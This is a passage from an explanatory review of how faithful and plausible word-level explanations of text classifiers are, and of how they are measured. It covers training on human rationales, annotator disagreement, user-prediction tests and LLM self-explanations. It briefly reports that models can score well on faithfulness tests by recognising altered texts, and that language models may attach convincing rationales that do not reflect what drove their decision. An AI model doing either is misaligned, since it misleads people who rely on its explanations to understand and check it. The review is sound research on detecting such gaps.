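The token F1 of zero reveals a problem in the classifier. "Sequel" is the more useful explanation, because a developer who sees it can add favourable reviews of sequels to the training data. Kamp and colleagues describe a similar problem in real classifiers meant to detect arguments, which often learn the vocabulary of particular topics instead of how arguments work in general. Comparing a model's behaviour with human rationales can expose such shortcuts, but only if the explanation is faithful. Researchers who find low agreement therefore need to test whether the explanation is faithful before they blame it.

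Jacovi and Goldberg reject human-marked words as a test of faithfulness for a similar reason. The marked words reflect what people think the model should do, but a good explanation method must also explain the model's wrong predictions.

### Does training on human rationales cost accuracy?

One remedy for a classifier that relies on "sequel" is to train it on the words people marked. Resck and colleagues tested what this does to accuracy. For each text, their method compares the human rationale with random selections of words from the same text, usually two. The classifier scores each selection for the correct class, and an extra loss rewards it for scoring the human rationale highest:

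contrastive loss = −log( exp(score of human rationale) / Σ exp(score of each selection) )

The sum includes the human rationale. If the rationale scores 2 and the two random selections score 0.5 and 0, the loss is 0.31. If all three score the same, the loss is 1.10.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the contrastive loss and the usual classification loss. Giving the contrastive loss more weight should make the classifier rely more on the words people marked. Resck and colleagues tried many weightings, including 30 for one hate-speech classifier, and compared each classifier's accuracy with the plausibility of its LIME explanations. They measured plausibility by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which reaches 100 when every marked word ranks above every unmarked one.

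The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between the selected classifiers and the same models trained without rationales. The TF-IDF model is a simple classifier based on weighted word counts.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 |
| Hate speech | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 |
| Hate speech | TF-IDF | −9.35 | +6.96 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 |
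| Film reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 |
| Film reviews | TF-IDF | +0.56 | +0.85 |
| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 |
| Tweets | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 |
| Tweets | TF-IDF | +0.24 | +0.40 |

Five of the nine classifiers improved in both plausibility and accuracy, so greater plausibility does not always reduce accuracy. But the largest gain in plausibility came with a drop of more than nine points in accuracy. Resck and colleagues also chose these classifiers by hand after looking at the test results, so gains of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. On film reviews, the relative gains they report imply that AUPRC started at only 11 or 12 and barely changed.

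The average gain can understate the improvement in explanations that were imperfect to begin with. For DistilBERT on hate speech, about half the explanations already matched the human marks perfectly, and AUPRC rose by 3.3 points on the rest.

These results concern accuracy and plausibility; the effect on faithfulness was mixed. In the same DistilBERT classifier, sufficiency improved by 0.25, but comprehensiveness worsened by 0.03. The better sufficiency is weak evidence of more faithful explanations, because the contrastive loss trains the classifier on rationales without the surrounding text. This training should make the classifier more confident when given a rationale alone, regardless of which words it relies on in a full text.

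### Training for accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility together

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, included faithfulness in the training goal. Their framework trains a classifier together with an extractor, a network that gives every word an importance score. The total loss is:

loss = classification loss + α₁ × faithfulness loss + α₂ × plausibility loss

The plausibility loss trains the extractor to give high scores to the words people marked. The faithfulness loss, based on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, trains the classifier to depend on the words the extractor scored highest. In the example above, the extractor would learn to highlight "dreadful". Removing that word lowers the probability by only 0.02, so the faithfulness loss would be high. Training would then make the explanation faithful by changing the classifier to rely more on "dreadful".

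Unlike the selector-and-predictor design, UNIREX lets the classifier read the whole text, which helps accuracy. Chan and colleagues devised a score that combines accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility, and the best version of UNIREX beat the strongest earlier methods on this score by an average of 32.9% across five datasets. This figure doesn't show how much faithfulness alone improved. They also report that people found UNIREX's rationales more plausible than those from other methods, and that a few marked examples were enough for high plausibility.

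UNIREX is good evidence that explanations need not sacrifice faithfulness to be convincing, with two reservations. It trains on the same two measures that it uses to test faithfulness, and Hsia and colleagues showed that a model can get excellent scores on both by recognising altered texts. It also needs some human rationales, which models such as HINT do without. If people mark too little of the evidence, forcing the classifier to depend on their marks should still reduce its accuracy.

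### Which people does the explanation have to convince?

Researchers who use token F1 and AUPRC usually assume that each text has one correct set of marked words. Muscato and colleagues examined this assumption with two hate-speech datasets. Three annotators marked each of about 20,000 English posts, and two experts marked each of 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians. Agreement about which words to mark was 0.49 for English and 0.62 for Portuguese, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement about the labels of the English posts was even lower, at 0.42.

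One English post attacks people who support immigration. The table shows how its three annotators responded.

| Annotator | Label | Words marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hate speech | illegal, immigration, islamic, liberal, progressives, globalists |
| 2 | offensive | immigration, islamic, culture, refugees, idiot, liberal, progressives, globalists |
| 3 | hate speech | illegal, immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists |

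If the gold standard keeps every word that at least two people marked, it is identical to annotator 1's list. A model that reproduced annotator 2's list would have a token F1 of 0.71, and one that reproduced annotator 3's would have 0.91. The lower score would partly reflect disagreement about the post, since annotator 2 considered it offensive and marked the insult "idiot", which the majority did not mark.

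Graded rationales keep this information. Each word's score is the share of annotators who marked it, so "immigration" gets 1 and "idiot" gets 0.33. Muscato and colleagues trained versions of a BERT classifier to match their attention to different kinds of rationale. The version trained on graded rationales also learned from graded labels, so it differed in more than its rationales. The table compares its best results with the results of the version trained on majority choices. AUPRC ranges from 0 to 1.

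| Measure | Dataset | Majority | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | English | 0.651 | 0.681 |
| Token F1 | Portuguese | 0.745 | 0.655 |
| AUPRC | English | 0.753 | 0.798 |
| AUPRC | Portuguese | 0.831 | 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that graded training generally gives better results, but here it did so only in English. Annotators agreed more in Portuguese, so a majority vote may have lost less information there, which could explain the difference. Each version was trained with a single random seed, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

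Graded training can also go wrong on individual texts. For the post in the table, another graded version highlighted every word that any annotator had marked. But it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7, although two of the three annotators chose "hate speech".

A plausibility score depends on whose judgement it is based on. Researchers can make the score easier to interpret by also reporting how well each annotator agrees with the others.

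### Why people should not judge faithfulness

Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate explanations of 40 posts. The raters judged plausibility and also faithfulness, by considering whether the prediction would change without the highlighted words. For one post, four of them gave the top score. However, they could only guess at the model's behavior, which a researcher could test by removing the words and running the model again.

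Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanations nor measurements of how well people work with them. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they make better decisions even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

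Such explanations are useful as a warning signal, and that may be enough for some purposes. But the improvement in users' decisions would come from a correlation between how plausible an explanation is and whether the answer is correct, so it would not show that the explanations were faithful.

### What people read into a highlight

An explanation can mislead even if it is both faithful and plausible. For example, a selector might learn to keep the word "plot" in negative reviews and "photography" in positive ones, whatever the reviewer thought of either, and the predictor might learn this code. If the model then highlights "plot" in a negative review and predicts "negative", the explanation is faithful because the predictor did use "plot", and plausible because the highlight looks sensible. A reader will probably conclude that the model found a complaint about the plot, but the selector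 may have recognised the review as negative from a remark about the acting.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, distinguish causal attribution from social attribution. Causal attribution identifies what led the model to its decision. Social attribution is the human behaviour that people read into the explanation, such as underlining a passage because it is persuasive. They call an explanation aligned if it is causally correct and the causes work the way readers assume. To achieve this, they propose contrastive highlights, which explain why the model chose one class instead of another.

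*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that alignment is a property of interpretations, not of the raw evidence. A mask value of 1 for "plot" means only that the predictor received the word. Interpreting that value as "the model disliked the plot" can make the explanation more convincing without making it more faithful.

Resck and colleagues take this work as an argument against pursuing plausibility at all, since an explanation method designed to convince people may justify decisions with false reasons. They reply that their training changes the classifier, not LIME. This is a reasonable defence, because if a classifier really uses sensible words, its explanation should show them. But it depends on LIME describing the new classifier correctly, and they acknowledge that their method assumes a perfectly faithful explainer, which they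 don't have.

### Can users predict what the model will do?

If people can't judge faithfulness directly, researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) calls a model simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

The sequel example shows why asking users to predict the classifier's output differs from asking them to rate explanations. Suppose users have to predict the label after "dreadful" is changed to "wonderful". Those who saw "sequel" highlighted will expect the label to stay "negative", which is probably right. Users who saw the more plausible explanation, with "dreadful" highlighted, will probably get it wrong because they will expect the label to change to "positive".

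Using a changed text also prevents the explanation from simply giving away the answer, as the coloured sentences did in the ratings of HINT.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data: one based on simple rules, one on the boundary between classes, one on prototypes, LIME, and a combination of all four. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the outputs of classifiers for tabular data, and prototypes helped people predict how a change to the input would affect the output. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

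This last result is a serious problem for studies that rely on ratings, including HINT's, because people may rate an explanation highly yet learn nothing about the model from it.

If users do badly on a prediction test, the explanation may be false, or it may be true but too hard to use. Good predictions on changed texts are still much better evidence of faithfulness than high ratings, especially when the changes separate a plausible reason from the model's actual one.

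### Large language models that explain their own classifications

A large language model can classify a text and then name the words that support its answer. These explanations tend to sound convincing, so their faithfulness needs to be judged separately from their plausibility too.

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) tested four fairly small open models, Gemma3, Llama3, Qwen3 and Mistral, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences, detecting signs of forced labour in news articles, and checking claims about climate change against statements from Wikipedia. The table shows how well the words the models chose as explanations agreed with human rationales, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement.

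| Task | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Agreement was highest for texts where the evidence is a few obvious words, such as short expressions of opinion. The low scores for climate claims are partly due to disagreement among the three people who marked those texts, whose average kappa with one another was only 0.36.

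In the sentiment and forced labour tasks, the models gave their answer first, so the rationale they wrote afterwards could not have influenced it. Brandl and Eberle also asked for a rationale only when the answer was correct. The results therefore don't show how plausible the models' explanations are when the answer is wrong, which is when a convincing explanation can do the most harm.

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the chosen words step by step and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the models' own rationales caused the steepest early falls, steeper than masking the words chosen by two post-hoc methods based on gradients and relevance scores. However, the models had listed their words without ranking them, so at each step Brandl and Eberle masked whichever remaining words had the greatest effect, whereas they masked the post-hoc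 methods' words in the order those methods ranked them. The effect was weaker when the models' words were masked in random order.

The comparison with human rationales is fairer, because those were ordered the same way. The models' words had at least as much effect as the words people chose. In the articles about forced labour, the influential words in human rationales were more often about victims' experiences, while those in the models' rationales were more often facts such as places, organisations and amounts. So the words in a model's rationale can matter to its answer without being the ones people would choose.

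The post-hoc methods also assigned high importance to formatting, such as the marker at the start of the model's input. That marker may be important to the model's calculation, but a reader learns nothing about forced labour from it.

However, Kamp and colleagues cite 2024 work by Fayyaz and co-authors in which post-hoc scores were more faithful than the explanations language models gave when asked, and also agreed better with human rationales. Which kind of explanation does better seems to depend on the models, tasks and tests.

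*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, by Avinash Patil, examines explanations of wrong answers as well as right ones. The language model DeepSeek-R1 labelled more than 100,000 texts and explained each label in free text. For every text, a simple linear classifier picked out up to five words that supported a class and up to five that counted against it. Patil then measured what share of these words appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

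| Texts | Answer | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | correct | 53% | 15% |
| News | wrong | 47% | 25% |
| Film reviews | correct | 28% | 13% |
| Film reviews | wrong | 21% | 20% |

Explanations of wrong answers mentioned more contradicting words, but this may not help readers spot errors, because the words may not contradict the answer being explained. Patil is inconsistent about which class the words support or contradict, but according to the description of the experiment, it is the class chosen by the linear classifier. Suppose that classifier correctly labels a review "positive" and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels it "negative". "Dreadful" then counts as a contradicting word even though it supports DeepSeek-R1's answer, so an explanation that mentions it would seem coherent to a reader.

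Patil notes that the study does not measure faithfulness to DeepSeek-R1, because the words come from a different model. The study does suggest that these explanations use real evidence in the text, including evidence for the wrong class.

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that a language model's success at predicting people's decisions and producing plausible rationales for them does not show that it can explain what actually led to those decisions. A system could predict a choice and then attach a story that fits. People do something similar. In a well-known experiment, researchers secretly swapped participants' choices, and participants gave convincing reasons for the swapped ones.

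The argument also applies to text classification, except that researchers can rerun a model with one word changed, which they can't do with a person's decision. Wang asks for evidence that distinguishes a real explanation from one that merely fits. If a language model has labeled a film review and explained its label, a researcher could give a second model the review and the label and ask it to justify the label. If the second model's rationale is as plausible as the first's, plausibility is no reason to believe that the first model has described its own reasoning. The researcher could then change the words on which the two rationales disagree and see which changes affect the first model's label.

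### Do readable topic summaries raise the same risk?

Topic summaries probably carry the same risk, though none of these studies tested them. A heading such as "Inconsistent plot", shown in red beside a negative prediction, reads like a reviewer's reason. But in HINT, the heading comes from a person or a separate program, and the topic has only a small effect on the prediction. A better heading would make the summary more convincing without changing the model. Measures of topic coherence can't detect this problem, because they don't test whether the topic influenced a decision.

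A prediction test could check whether an explanation that people find clear also gives them an accurate picture of the model. Researchers could show people HINT's summary of a review and ask how the probability of "negative" would change if one sentence were deleted, or if the sentence kept its words but HINT assigned it to another topic. In the simplified three-sentence review, deleting the praise for the actors had a much larger effect than swapping the topic values of the first sentence. If people expected both changes to matter equally, the summary would have misled them about the model, even if they found it clear.
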